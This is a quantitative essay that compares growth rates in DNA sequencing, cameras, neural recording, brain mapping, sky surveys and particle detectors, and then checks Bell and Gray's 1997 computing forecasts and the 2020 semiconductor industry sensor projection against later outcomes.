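Over the whole period the cost fell by a factor of about 181,000, halving every 14 months on average, but the rate was not close to that average in any of the four periods. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* compares this fall with a 100-fold improvement under Moore's law. Doubling every two years would give about a 1,300-fold improvement, so sequencing beat Moore's law by less than the comparison suggests. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes that the series is not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting for it would increase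 the average yearly fall of about 44% by only one or two percentage points.

The sharp fall began when the centres changed their method. The older machines read 96 DNA fragments at a time, each in its own thin tube, while the new ones spread millions of fragments over a surface. In the most common design, the machine adds one fluorescent base at a time to every fragment and photographs the whole surface after each step, so one camera reads all the fragments at once.

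Each reading got worse, since the new machines read only 75 to 150 bases at a time instead of 500 to 600. Laboratories therefore had to read each position about 30 times instead of six, and they relied on computers to match the short pieces to a known human genome. To calculate the cost per genome, NHGRI multiplies the cost per million bases by 3,000 (the size of the genome in millions of bases) and then by 6 for the old machines or 30 for the new ones. A genome required 18,000 million bases at about $5,300 per million in 2001, and 90,000 million at about 0.6 cents per million in 2022. The cost per base thus fell 900,000-fold, five times as much as the cost per genome.

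*Sequencing the Connectome* reported that sequencing costs fell 1,000-fold between January 2008 and July 2011. It called this a 15-fold yearly improvement, but over three and a half years it works out to about sevenfold a year. The paper warned that such a rate could not last indefinitely, but added that another factor of 100 or more over the next few years would not be surprising. A further 100-fold drop took more than a decade, even by manufacturers' own prices.

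Those prices appear to have fallen quickly again since 2022. Element Biosciences announced a $100 genome in February 2026, according to Human Progress' *San Diego startup goes toe to toe with gene sequencing giant Illumina* (2026), and Ultima Genomics announced a $60 one in October. The $60 price does not cover the same things as NHGRI's $525, so the cost may not have halved every 17 months, as comparing the two would imply. Ultima Genomics (2025) advertised an $80 genome at $0.24 per million fragments read. At that price, $80 buys 333 million fragments, which is roughly one genome if each is 300 bases long, and leaves nothing for labour or the machine.

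The price of sequencing a genome has fallen much more slowly within any one company's figures. Ultima's price went from $80 to $60 in 20 months, a halving time of four years. Illumina (2025), the market leader, puts its price at $1,000 in 2015 and about $200 in 2025, a halving time of 4.3 years. Cheaper genomes may also be less complete. Illumina objects that Ultima's accuracy figures for an earlier machine exclude 4.2% of the genome, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

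### Cameras, counting noise and diffraction

Cameras have no official series like NHGRI's, but launch prices, including a lens, give a rough idea:

| Camera | Year | Pixels | Price | Pixels per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple QuickTake 100 | 1994 | 0.3 million | $749 | 410 |
| Canon Digital Rebel | 2003 | 6.3 million | $999 | 6,300 |
| Nikon D3200 | 2012 | 24.2 million | $700 | 35,000 |
| Canon EOS R50 | 2023 | 24.2 million | $800 | 30,000 |

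Pixels per dollar doubled about every 2.4 years until 2003, then every 3.5 years until 2012. Growth then stopped, apart from a small gain when prices are adjusted for inflation. Most buyers had enough pixels by then, and manufacturers worked on autofocus and video instead. In phones, pixels kept shrinking, from 1.4 micrometres wide around 2009 to 0.56 in 2022, so their area halved about every five years.

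Smaller pixels come up against two physical limits. Light arrives as photons at random moments, so a pixel that receives $N$ photons on average will typically be off by $\sqrt{N}$. The relative error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

A brightness measurement from 100 photons is uncertain by 10%. Reducing the uncertainty to 5% takes 400 photons, and reducing it to 1% takes 10,000. Doubling the precision takes four times as many photons. A pixel half as wide collects a quarter of the light, so its relative error doubles.

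Better electronics can no longer make cameras much more sensitive to light. Photographic film recorded at most a few per cent of the photons that hit it, while the best scientific sensors now record over 90%, so a perfect sensor would record only about a tenth more. Electronic noise has also fallen to less than one electron per pixel in some scientific cameras. Collecting more photons requires a larger lens, a longer exposure or a brighter scene, and none of these is becoming exponentially easier to obtain.

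The other limit is diffraction. Light spreads out when it passes through an opening, so even a perfect lens turns a point into a small disc. Its diameter is

$$d = 2.44 \, \lambda F$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $F$ the lens's focal length divided by the width of its opening. For green light ($\lambda = 0.55$ micrometres) and a typical phone lens ($F = 1.8$), the disc is 2.4 micrometres wide. It covers about 15 of the smallest phone pixels. Dividing it among still more pixels adds very little detail, and phones often combine neighbouring pixels into one anyway.

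A light microscope can't separate details much closer than 0.2 micrometres for the same reason. Biologists can see finer detail by making fluorescent molecules light up a few at a time and calculating the centre of each blurred spot. But the precision of each centre also improves only with the square root of the number of photons, so the extra resolution requires longer measurements.

### Recording from neurons

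In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording plotted how many neurons experimenters had recorded at once in 56 studies since the 1950s. The number had doubled every 7.4 ± 0.4 years. They projected that physiologists would record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, judges that the projection has largely held, because recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine.

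Doubling every 7.4 years gives a factor of about 110 in fifty years, whereas Moore's law gives 33 million. Among later estimates, Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still puts the doubling time at about seven years, and *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* finds essentially the same pace in the decade after 2011. The corrected analysis in xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) gives 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions.

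Much of the recent progress with electrodes comes from Neuropixels, silicon needles made with the same methods as computer chips. The original 2017 design could record from 384 sites at once. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* describes a version that can record from four times as many.

Microscopes can record from far more neurons than electrodes can, by detecting fluorescent molecules that light up when a neuron is active. Manley, Demas and colleagues imaged a million neurons in mouse cortex almost simultaneously. At 7.4 years per doubling, going from a thousand neurons to a million would have taken 74 years. But these microscopes are too slow to show individual electrical pulses and work poorly deep in the brain. The two methods also differ much less in readings per second than in the number of neurons recorded. A microscope that scans a million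 neurons twice a second takes two million readings per second, while electrodes that sample 1,000 neurons every millisecond take one million.

Living tissue limits both electrodes and fluorescence imaging. Each electrode displaces and damages some of the tissue it is meant to measure. Bright light bleaches the fluorescent molecules and heats the brain. If the total light is fixed, imaging 100 times as many neurons leaves each with a hundredth of the photons, which makes the relative error of each measurement ten times as large.

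In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) examined how physical constraints such as heat would affect recording every neuron in a mouse brain. A channel on a present-day Neuropixels probe uses about 50 microwatts. At that rate, one channel for each of the mouse's roughly 75 million neurons would produce about 3,750 watts of heat, about twice the power of an electric kettle, in a brain that weighs half a gram.

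Recording more neurons also brings diminishing returns. Stevenson and Kording used a model to predict one neuron's activity from that of the others, and its accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded. If that number doubles every seven years, accuracy rises by only a fixed amount in each seven-year period, and it should level off once the recording includes most of the relevant neurons.

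Researchers still disagree about how many neurons they need to record. Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* describes evidence that 100 neurons give roughly the same information as larger samples, at least in simple tasks. But Manley and colleagues kept finding new independent patterns of activity as they added neurons, with no sign of a limit up to a million. Both results can hold if a few patterns are enough to describe a simple task. In Manley and colleagues' data, 16 patterns related to behaviour accounted for half of the variation. The function of the many remaining patterns is unclear.

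### Mapping brain tissue

To map how neurons are connected, which recording their activity does not reveal, researchers usually cut dead tissue into very thin slices, image each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron through the stack. The first complete map of a nervous system, published in 1986, covered a worm's 302 neurons. A map of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024 covered about 139,000. The number of neurons mapped therefore doubled every 4.3 years on average, though two points are weak evidence for a steady trend.

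In a project on mouse cortex, five automated microscopes took about six months to image one cubic millimetre. At that speed they would need some 250 years for the whole brain, which is roughly 500 times as large. More microscopes would solve this, but the analysis is harder to speed up. Software traced the fly's neurons, and people then spent about 33 working years correcting its mistakes. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a mouse brain would take almost 18,000 working years, and mouse neurons are larger and more complicated.

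*Sequencing the Connectome* proposed a cheaper way. Biologists would give every neuron a unique DNA barcode, join the barcodes of connected neurons and read the pairs with a sequencer. The paper assumed that a mouse cortex has 4 million neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection needs two barcodes of 20 bases:

$$4 \times 10^6 \times 10^3 \times 2 \times 20 = 1.6 \times 10^{11} \text{ bases}$$

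Reading three times as many bases should catch 95% of the connections, because random sampling misses a fraction $e^{-3}$, or 5%. This would have cost $48,000 at 10 cents per million bases, and would cost about $320 at Ultima's latest price. Nobody has mapped a mouse cortex this way, because the difficult step is joining the right barcodes at billions of connections, which cheaper sequencing doesn't help with.

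### Sky surveys

Astronomers have increased the number of pixels in their survey cameras at a fairly steady pace. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey began in 2000 with about 120 million pixels. The Dark Energy Survey followed in 2012 with 570 million, and the Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in 2025, has 3.2 billion. The doubling time is a little over five years in both intervals.

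In *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management*, a report for US particle physicists, Butler, Mount and Hildreth (2013) gave Rubin's planned output as 15 terabytes a night. At two bytes per pixel, one image is 6.4 gigabytes, so 15 terabytes is about 2,300 images, or one every 15 seconds for ten hours. Sloan produced about 200 gigabytes a night, so nightly data volume has doubled every four years.

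The price of storage has fallen even faster. In 2000, the hard disks needed to store one copy of a night's data would have cost about $2,000. Today, the disks for a night of Rubin's much larger output cost a few hundred dollars. Searching and reprocessing the data is harder than storing it. Butler and colleagues expected the images and catalogues to exceed 120 petabytes in ten years, and warned that some studies, such as those of dark energy, would need the original images and a lot of computing.

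A sharper camera would add little at the Rubin Observatory, because the atmosphere blurs stars to about 0.7 arcseconds, roughly 40 times the blur from diffraction at the telescope's 8.4-metre mirror. The mirror is large so that it can collect more photons, which reduces counting noise. A space telescope avoids the atmosphere, but its radio link to Earth can limit how much data it returns. Butler and colleagues found that the radio link determined how much data the particle detectors flown in space could keep.

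### Particle detectors

The detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) produce far more data than anyone can store. Butler and colleagues put the output at over a petabyte per second. At that rate, a detector running for ten million seconds a year would produce 10 zettabytes, more than the world's fixed networks carried in 2025.

Almost all of these data describe collisions that physicists already understand. Fast electronics process a coarse version of each event and discard most events within microseconds. Ordinary computers then analyse the rest more carefully and keep perhaps one in a hundred. Together with other reductions, this cuts the flow about a million-fold, to the one gigabyte per second that physicists planned to store from 2015. They chose how much to keep based partly on what they wanted to study and perhaps even more on what they could afford.

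Butler and colleagues compared these recorded rates with the equipment that experiments had bought over three decades. They calculated how much processing power, disk space and long-distance network capacity a million dollars had bought. Processing power doubled every 1.3 years on average, and disk capacity grew almost as fast. Network capacity broke from its trend and jumped because European governments ended the telephone monopolies.

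They then added the raw data rates of two experiments to the chart. BaBar, at the SLAC laboratory in California, started in 1999, and ATLAS, at the LHC, started about a decade later. Both rates were about equally far from the technology curve, even though the curve doubles every 1.3 years and so rises by a factor of about 200 in ten years. The comparison covers only two experiments, but it suggests that physicists record more data as storage and computing get cheaper, and discard what they can't afford to keep.

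The growth in the rate at which the LHC records data supports this. Zaslavsky, Perera and Georgakopoulos (2013), in *Sensing as a Service and Big Data*, report that its four detectors produced 13 petabytes in 2010. Over ten million seconds, that is roughly 0.3 gigabytes per second for each detector. Reaching one gigabyte per second in 2015 required a doubling about every three years, much slower than every 1.3 years. Butler and colleagues saw signs that computing equipment was also improving more slowly during this time.

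Their storage forecasts have been fairly accurate. They wrote that 30 years of exponential growth in disk capacity per dollar was "almost certainly over", because the magnetic bits were close to the size at which they become unstable and the consumer market was shrinking. A gigabyte of disk cost about 4 cents in 2013 and about 1.5 cents ten years later, so the time it took for the price to halve had risen from under two years to about seven. They expected tape capacity to double every three years. The capacity of a standard cartridge rose from 2.5 terabytes in 2012 to 30 in 2025, doubling about every 3.5 years.

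They also found that the number of separate reads per second from a million dollars' worth of disks had hardly changed in two decades, because disks were not spinning any faster. A disk with 100 times the capacity therefore takes about 100 times as long to read in small, scattered pieces. Storage capacity had kept up with the detectors, but finding particular events in the stored data had not become cheaper.

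### How cheap computing makes poor sensors useful

Averaging $n$ readings reduces random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, if their errors are independent. A hundred such sensors can therefore match a good one even if each is ten times as noisy. Cheap computing helps to combine the readings. In the dark, a phone takes a burst of perhaps nine pictures, lines them up and averages them, which cuts the noise to a third. Google uses the motion sensors in Android phones to detect earthquakes. Each sensor is much worse than a seismometer, but many phones shaking in the order a seismic wave would reach them are good evidence of an earthquake.

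Sequencing depends on the same idea. If 1% of the bases in a read are wrong, which is the usual standard, reading a human genome once would give 30 million errors. Comparing 30 reads of each position removes nearly all the random ones. Repeated reads don't help where the machine makes the same mistake every time, just as averaging doesn't correct a hundred thermometers that all read two degrees too high. Zook and Schroeder make the more general point that a sensor can only lose information about what it measures. Software can make better use of the recorded data but can't recover information the sensor missed.

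Computing can also become the limit. *Bio and health informatics meets cloud*, written when sequencing costs were falling fastest, warned that sequencing output was growing fivefold a year while computers took 18 to 24 months to double in performance. At those rates, the computing available per base would have fallen by more than two-thirds each year. The warning was reasonable, but from late 2011 to 2022 the cost of sequencing halved only every 2.7 years, slightly more slowly than computing improved.

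Zaslavsky and colleagues describe a similar gap for sensors in general, where organisations can analyse a shrinking share of their data. Their example is aircraft engines, whose readings are examined closely mainly after a crash. Analysing only a small share need not be a loss, since most readings from a healthy engine are nearly identical.

### Is there a Moore's law for sensors?

The series for sequencing, cameras, recorded neurons, brain maps, sky surveys and particle detectors do not support a general law of improvement. Their doubling times range from five months to more than seven years. This spread might be expected, since Magee's group found that improvement rates vary widely between technologies. The series also measure different things, such as cost per genome and number of neurons, which have no common unit. Even so, NHGRI draws Moore's law on its charts for comparison, and neuroscientists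 often use the name for the growth in recorded neurons.

The rate of improvement also changes over time within each series. A projection made in October 2011 from the previous four years of sequencing costs would have put the cost of a genome below one cent by the end of 2019. The actual cost was about $900. Pixels per dollar stopped improving with little warning. The two steadiest series, recorded neurons and survey-camera pixels, are also among the slowest, which fits Farmer and Lafond's finding that fast-improving technologies are more volatile.

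The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the number of sensing elements can grow exponentially for decades where manufacturers can make the sensing part like a computer chip, as with camera pixels and Neuropixels. Growth slows when available light, diffraction, heat or demand limits it, and the limit differs between sensors. Forecasters should therefore extend each sensor's trend separately, with wide error bars, and look for the limit it will reach first. For instruments such as the LHC's detectors, which already produce far more data than anyone can keep, the cost of storage and analysis is a better guide to future data volumes than the sensor's rate of improvement.

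## Bell and Gray's 1997 projection to 2047

*The Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997) projected how computing, networks and the devices that connect them to the physical world would develop over the next fifty years. Gordon Bell had run research and development at the minicomputer maker Digital Equipment. He and Jim Gray extended established trends and assumed no major discontinuity. They left out quantum computing and unforeseen inventions but counted on lucky advances in materials.

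Bell and Gray used Bell's 1975 theory to predict from these trends when new products would appear. According to the theory, the price of a given function falls by about 20% a year, or roughly tenfold in ten years ($0.8^{10} = 0.11$). A cheaper kind of computer can then appear, with new makers and new uses, as minicomputers and PCs had done. Each new kind also needs a suitable interface and network, so Bell and Gray projected those too.

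### Three growth rates

Bell and Gray wrote that processor speed, storage capacity and transmission rates were all growing 60% a year in 1997. Fifty years of growth at that rate gives an increase by a factor of $1.6^{50}$, or about 16 billion. They used the rounder figure of a hundredfold per decade, which gives 10 billion.

They considered it "safe to predict" a gain of at least 100,000-fold, and explained why in a footnote. The American semiconductor industry's 1994 roadmap implied 450 times as many transistors per chip by 2010. After that, growth of only 16% a year would be enough to reach 100,000-fold by 2047. For 2026, the two paths give

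$$1.6^{29} \approx 830{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 450 \times 1.16^{16} \approx 4{,}800.$$

The slow path reaches a 100,000-fold increase by 2047, with most of the growth coming before 2010. Steady growth of 26% a year would produce the same increase by 2047, but only about an 800-fold increase by 2026.

Bell and Gray gave another rate for complete systems, whose prices fell only 20% a year because packaging and distribution have fixed costs. At that rate, a dollar buys 25% more each year, or about 650 times as much after 29 years. That is less than a thousandth of the gain on the fast path, but the slower rate would have been more useful to a PC buyer planning in 1997.

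### Comparing machines at the same price

A fair test needs two machines of the same class and similar real price. According to The National CIO Review, Dell's Workstation 400 started at $3,705 in 1997. That is about $7,700 in today's money. Its slower processor option was a 266 MHz Pentium II, which could do at most one 64-bit operation per cycle, or 266 million per second.

In 2026, a similar sum buys a workstation with a 32-core AMD Threadripper 9970X. Each core can do 32 such operations per cycle at 4 GHz, so the chip's peak is about 4.1 trillion per second, a 15,000-fold gain. The table compares this with other choices. The AI chip in the table is Nvidia's B300, and its gain is divided by six to adjust for an assumed price of $45,000.

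| Machine and metric | Gain, 1997–2026 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| One processor core, integer programs | 46× | 14% |
| AI chip, 64-bit peak | 800× | 26% |
| *Slow path* | *4,800×* | *34%* |
| Workstation, 64-bit peak | 15,000× | 39% |
| PC with a gaming graphics card, 32-bit peak | 400,000× | 56% |
| *Fast path* | *830,000×* | *60%* |
| AI chip, 16-bit peak | 1.4 million× | 63% |
| AI chip, 4-bit peak | 9 million× | 74% |

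The first row comes from Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026), which fits trends to results from SPECint, a standard set of integer programs. Yearly growth fell from 25.9% on the 1995 version of the test to 10.5% on the 2017 version, and chaining the rates together gives a 46-fold gain. This row doesn't compare machines at the same price, and the best desktops may have gained two or three times as much, because the trends include slow machines as well as fast ones.

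Much of the difference between the first row and the workstation's 15,000-fold increase depends on how well a program uses the hardware. Longbottom ran the same simple version of Linpack on many PCs for *Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets*. A 75 MHz Pentium reached 7.6 million operations per second and a 2021 laptop reached 3,541 million, about 470 times as many. A version tuned to use every core reached 132 billion on an inexpensive four-core chip from 2020, according to *Linpack benchmark in DP (double precision, 64bit)*.

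In 4-bit arithmetic, the B300 is the best machine in the table and beats the fast path by a factor of 11, but 4-bit precision is far too coarse for most of what people did with computers in 1997. In 64-bit arithmetic, it is nearly the worst, because it is slower than the workstation and about six times as expensive. The low-precision rows also overstate its advantage somewhat, because the Pentium II had instructions that handled several short integers at once, which Intel (1997) advertised for video and graphics.

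Bell and Gray's own chart measures processing speed in instructions per second, and the integer programs are the closest match to this. On many separate tasks, 32 cores that are each 46 times as fast would give about a 1,500-fold increase. That is a third of the increase on the slow path, or close to all of it if 46 is too low. The fast path has therefore failed for general-purpose computers but roughly held for hardware that does large amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel.

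Measured by the 64-bit speed of workstations, computing power would need to grow only 9% a year from now on to bring the total gain to 100,000-fold by 2047. Reaching 10 billion-fold would require growth of 89% a year, higher than any rate in the table.

Bell and Gray also estimated when a computer could render the film *Toy Story* in real time. Each frame took seven hours to compute on a processor that executed 165 million instructions per second. Showing 24 frames per second would therefore need a machine $7 \times 3{,}600 \times 24 \approx 605{,}000$ times as fast, or about 100 trillion operations per second. They expected such a computer around 2030, and thought that better algorithms could bring real-time rendering forward to 2010. Had speed grown 60% a year from 1994, hardware alone would have been fast enough by 2022, so they must have assumed slower growth for this estimate, about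 45% a year. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card with a list price of $2,000, reached about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second in 2025.

### Parallel machines

Bell and Gray expected clusters, groups of ordinary computers joined by a fast network, to replace mainframes and run the web, and clusters have since done both. They thought clusters were unlikely to be useful for technical computing, because its calculations need constant communication between processors. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, they expected scientists to keep using descendants of Cray's vector machines for the foreseeable future. Vector machines apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and these descendants keep their data in one shared memory.

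A highly parallel machine, ASCI Red, had set the speed record three months before the date on Bell and Gray's chapter. *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* reports that it passed a trillion operations per second on Linpack in December 1996. It had 7,264 Pentium Pro processors, the kind Intel also sold for office computers, and it led the supercomputer ranking until 2000, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*.

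Bell had reasons to doubt predictions about computing. In his talk *The Folly of Prediction*, he said that he had planned a 1,000-processor machine with shared memory for 1989, but that nobody had one until 1996. He had also bet against the computer designer Danny Hillis, who expected massively parallel machines to do most scientific computing by 1995.

Four years after the chapter, Bell and Gray (2001) reversed their view in *High Performance Computing* and now expected clusters to be the main computing structure by 2010. Vector machines had fallen from 332 of the 500 fastest computers in 1993 to 50 in 2001. Bell and Gray still worried about efficiency, because clusters typically delivered 5–15% of their peak speed on real applications, compared with 30–50% for shared-memory machines. A reply, also called *High performance computing*, objected that they were using "cluster" for nearly all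 parallel computers built from replicated parts. Some of the reversal therefore comes from a broader definition of "cluster", but the decline of vector machines does not depend on that definition.

Their 2001 paper also contains a very accurate hardware forecast. They wrote that once a chip with several processors approached 100 billion operations per second, a machine that did $10^{15}$ operations per second would need only 10,000 of them. IBM's Roadrunner passed $10^{15}$ in 2008 with about 12,000 chips, each doing almost exactly 100 billion.

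Parallel computing accounts for most of the growth at the top since 1997. TOP500 lists ASCI Red at $1.068 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s on Linpack. LineShine, still the leader according to TOP500 (2026), is about 2.06 million times as fast. That factor breaks down as follows:

$$\underbrace{6.2}_{\text{more chips}} \times \underbrace{304}_{\text{cores per chip}} \times \underbrace{1{,}080}_{\text{speed per core}} \approx 2.06 \text{ million}$$

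Even the last factor comes largely from parallelism. ASCI Red's processors ran at 200 MHz, and the fastest processors on sale today run at about 6 GHz, so clock speed can account for a factor of 30 at most. The rest comes from doing more operations per cycle. Bell and Gray had expected processors to gain "only slightly more parallelism" of this kind.

Higher spending also contributed. ASCI Red cost about $50 million, or $100 million in today's money. El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced, cost about $600 million and is 1.7 million times as fast as ASCI Red. The gain per inflation-adjusted dollar is about 300,000-fold. Bell also accounted for spending in his talk, where he split a 2,000-fold speedup between 1987 and 1997 into factors of 100 from Moore's law, two from bigger budgets and ten from the switch to mass-produced microprocessors.

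### Networks

Bell and Gray expected existing copper telephone wires to carry 5 to 20 Mbit/s within 10 to 25 years. ADSL2+, standardised in 2003, slightly exceeded this, and its successor VDSL2 reached about 100 Mbit/s on lines of a few hundred metres. The projection was about right for homes several kilometres from the exchange.

Bell and Gray expected fibre to reach most homes by 2047, with several gigabits per second on each wavelength of light. Most fixed broadband connections in China, South Korea and Spain already use fibre, and common systems carry 2.5 or 10 Gbit/s per wavelength, shared among a few dozen homes. The forecast looks too cautious for those countries, though most homes in the world still have no fibre.

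Bell and Gray claimed that transmission rates grew 60% a year, but by their own figures local networks had become ten times as fast each decade, which is 26% a year. Starting from gigabit Ethernet in 1997, growth of 26% a year would have given 500 Gbit/s in 2024, and growth of 60% more than 300,000 Gbit/s. The Ethernet standard reached 800 Gbit/s that year.

Bell and Gray were also unsure when telephone, television and data would share one connection. Their table of future computers gives 2010 as the date, but elsewhere they call the prospects before 2010 "not bright" and hope for a single connection by 2047. Many households had all three over one Internet connection by the early 2010s.

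### Speech, vision and body networks

Bell and Gray forecast how people would use sensors but gave no growth rate for sensor performance. The dates in their forecasts are easier to check than the accompanying descriptions.

| Date given | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Computers and phones controlled by speech | Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011; Amazon launched the Echo speaker in 2014 |
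| 2020 | Speech and vision built into objects for $1–10 of chip area, including books and papers that identify themselves | Cheap speakers and doorbells recognise words or people; books and papers do not identify themselves |
| 2025 | Body networks with artificial retinas and cochleas, display glasses, and implants for virtually every part of the body | Watches, glucose sensors and display glasses are on sale; more than a million people have had cochlear implants, but very few have retinal ones |

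The forecast for 2001 was about a decade early, even if the first version of Siri, which understood only a limited range of requests, counts as meeting it. Bell and Gray also expected every system with electronics to have speech input and output by 2010, but most household appliances still don't.

The forecast for 2020 was right about the cost of the electronics but wrong about which objects would contain them. A microphone and a small chip that recognises a few words cost no more than Bell and Gray expected, but a printed barcode identifies a book for almost nothing, so publishers have little reason to add electronics. The body networks predicted for 2025 arrived mainly as devices people wear. Cochlear implants were already in use in 1997, and the best-known retinal implant, the Argus II, reached only about 350 people before its maker stopped producing it in 2019.

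Storage is no longer much of an obstacle to the "ultimate personal assistant", which would record everything its owner read, heard and saw. Bell and Gray estimated that a lifetime of compressed speech takes 1.2 terabytes, which now fits on a memory card. A lifetime of video takes a petabyte, which would fill about $15,000 worth of hard disks. Few people record their lives this way, though they could afford to record the sound.

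### Cautious about hardware, optimistic about software?

Bell and Gray wrote that their past hardware forecasts had mostly been too conservative and that Bell's software forecasts had tended to be too optimistic. Bell's record before 1997 largely supports this. In 1972 he expected progress in chips to level off after six years. In his talk he blamed that forecast on his work as an engineer, which kept him from seeing beyond the next two three-year product generations. In 1960 he thought useful speech recognition was 20 years away, and he later judged that it had taken 40.

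His 1975 price forecast was also too cautious, although Bell and Gray called it accurate. He expected the price of an eight-megabyte computer to fall from $1 million in 1975 to $8,000 in 1997, or roughly 20% a year. An ordinary PC in 1997 had at least twice as much memory and cost about $2,000. Bell and Gray acknowledged that he had missed the effect of mass production on prices.

The pattern is much weaker for the forecasts Bell and Gray made in 1997. They were too cautious about copper lines and parallel machines, but too optimistic about memory and storage. They repeated the industry roadmap's forecast of eight-gigabyte memory chips by 2010. The largest chips that year held about half a gigabyte, and the largest in common use today hold four. They expected a CD to hold 20 gigabytes by 2000, but discs of that capacity became common only with Blu-ray in 2006. The number of bits per square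 inch of hard disk had been growing by over 50% a year, but between 1996 and 2024 it rose about 1,700-fold, or 30% a year.

Their software forecasts erred in both directions too. Bell had two bets with the AI researcher Raj Reddy for 2003, on whether AI would have affected society as much as the transistor and whether a self-driving production car would be on sale. Neither had happened by then. But Bell and Gray thought it unlikely that a computer could pose as a person on video without detection within fifty years. In 2024, an employee in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were computer-generated imitations of his colleagues. Criminals had planned the deception, so the computer wasn't conversing on its own, but convincing synthetic video had arrived 23 years before the fifty years were up.

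## The semiconductor industry's 2020 projection of sensors, data and computing energy

Bell and Gray gave growth rates for processors, storage and networks, but not for sensors. In October 2020, two American organisations published a projection that combined all four with the energy computing would use. The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) funds university research on behalf of chip companies and government agencies, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents the industry in Washington. Their *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* drew on five workshops and a committee of more than 40 people, mostly from companies such as Intel, Samsung and IBM and from US national laboratories.

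SRC and SIA used the Plan to ask the US government for an additional $3.4 billion a year throughout the decade, which would have tripled federal funding for semiconductor research. Older industry roadmaps had set detailed targets for making transistors smaller. SRC and SIA instead projected future demand, argued that existing technology could not meet it, and set research goals, such as a millionfold improvement in energy efficiency, without specifying how to reach them.

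### Measuring what the world can store, send and compute

The computing part of the Plan extends a trend that Hilbert and López (2011) measured for 1986 to 2007 in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*. They used more than 1,100 sources to cover 60 technologies, from newspapers and vinyl records to hard disks and mobile phones.

In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, Hilbert and López (2012) estimated stored and transmitted data from the number of devices, the amount of data each one held or carried, and how much the data was compressed. Compression lets the same disk hold more. The usual video format of 2007 took up a sixtieth of the space of uncompressed video, so they counted a megabyte of uncompressed video from 1986 as a sixtieth of a megabyte. For video, better compression alone raised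 the capacity of the same hardware by more than 20% a year. Data on compression were so scarce that Hilbert and López chose only four years to measure: 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007.

| Capacity | In 2007 | Growth per year, 1986–2007 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second | 58% | 18 months |
| Two-way telecommunication | 65 exabytes a year | 28% | 34 months |
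| Storage | 290 exabytes | 23% | 40 months |
| Broadcasting | 1.9 zettabytes a year | 6% | 12 years |

The revised figures in Hilbert and López are slightly higher for computing (61%), storage (25%) and broadcasting (7%).

The growth rate of telecommunication changed greatly over the period these averages cover. Vipul Naik, in research notes on the world's computing, quotes growth of 6% a year for the first seven years, 23% for the next seven and 60% for the last seven, when broadband spread. Extrapolating either the average or the latest rate would have overestimated the present growth of Internet traffic on fixed networks, which is below 20% a year.

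General-purpose computers, such as PCs, servers and phones, made up 41% of the world's computing capacity in 1986 but 3% in 2007, according to Hilbert and López. The rest was in chips built for particular tasks, increasingly graphics chips. SRC and SIA projected energy use only for general-purpose computing, so their trend left out the kind of chip that now runs most AI.

### 45 trillion sensors

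SRC and SIA cited forecasts of about 45 trillion sensors in 2032, which would generate more than a million zettabytes, or $10^{27}$ bytes, a year. Dividing the data by the number of sensors and the seconds in a year gives

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{27} \text{ bits}}{4.5 \times 10^{13} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \text{ s}} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{6} \text{ bit/s}$$

The average sensor would have to produce 5.6 Mbit/s continuously. That is slightly more than the data rate of a high-definition film and about 470,000 times the output of a 12-bit thermometer read once a second. SRC and SIA estimate the combined sensory input of all people at about $10^{17}$ bit/s, or 13 Mbit/s per person. The average sensor would therefore produce nearly half as much data as one person's senses, although many sensors measure only a quantity such as temperature or pressure.

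Cameras could raise the average. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 1.5 Gbit/s, so one camera in every 270 sensors would be enough, even if the others produced almost nothing. But that would require about 170 billion cameras, or 20 for every person, all running constantly.

The projected number of sensors looks doubtful too. IoT Analytics, a market-research company, expected about 21 billion connected devices by the end of 2025, not counting phones and computers, with growth of 14% a year. Seven more years at that rate would give 53 billion. Even with another ten billion phones and computers, 45 trillion sensors would mean more than 700 per device, and a phone has perhaps 10 to 20. The SIA reported that companies shipped 1.15 trillion semiconductor devices of all kinds in 2021. At that rate, making 45 trillion sensors would take the industry's entire output for 39 years.

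Nobody has a complete count of the world's sensors, partly because it isn't clear what should count as one. If every pixel counted separately, the 12-megapixel cameras of four million phones would be enough to reach 45 trillion.

Estimates of data volumes also point to much slower growth. The research company IDC estimated that people and machines created or copied 64 zettabytes of data in 2020, and expected that volume to grow 23% a year until 2025. At that rate, it would reach about 770 zettabytes in 2032. To reach a million zettabytes by then, it would have to more than double every year for 12 years.

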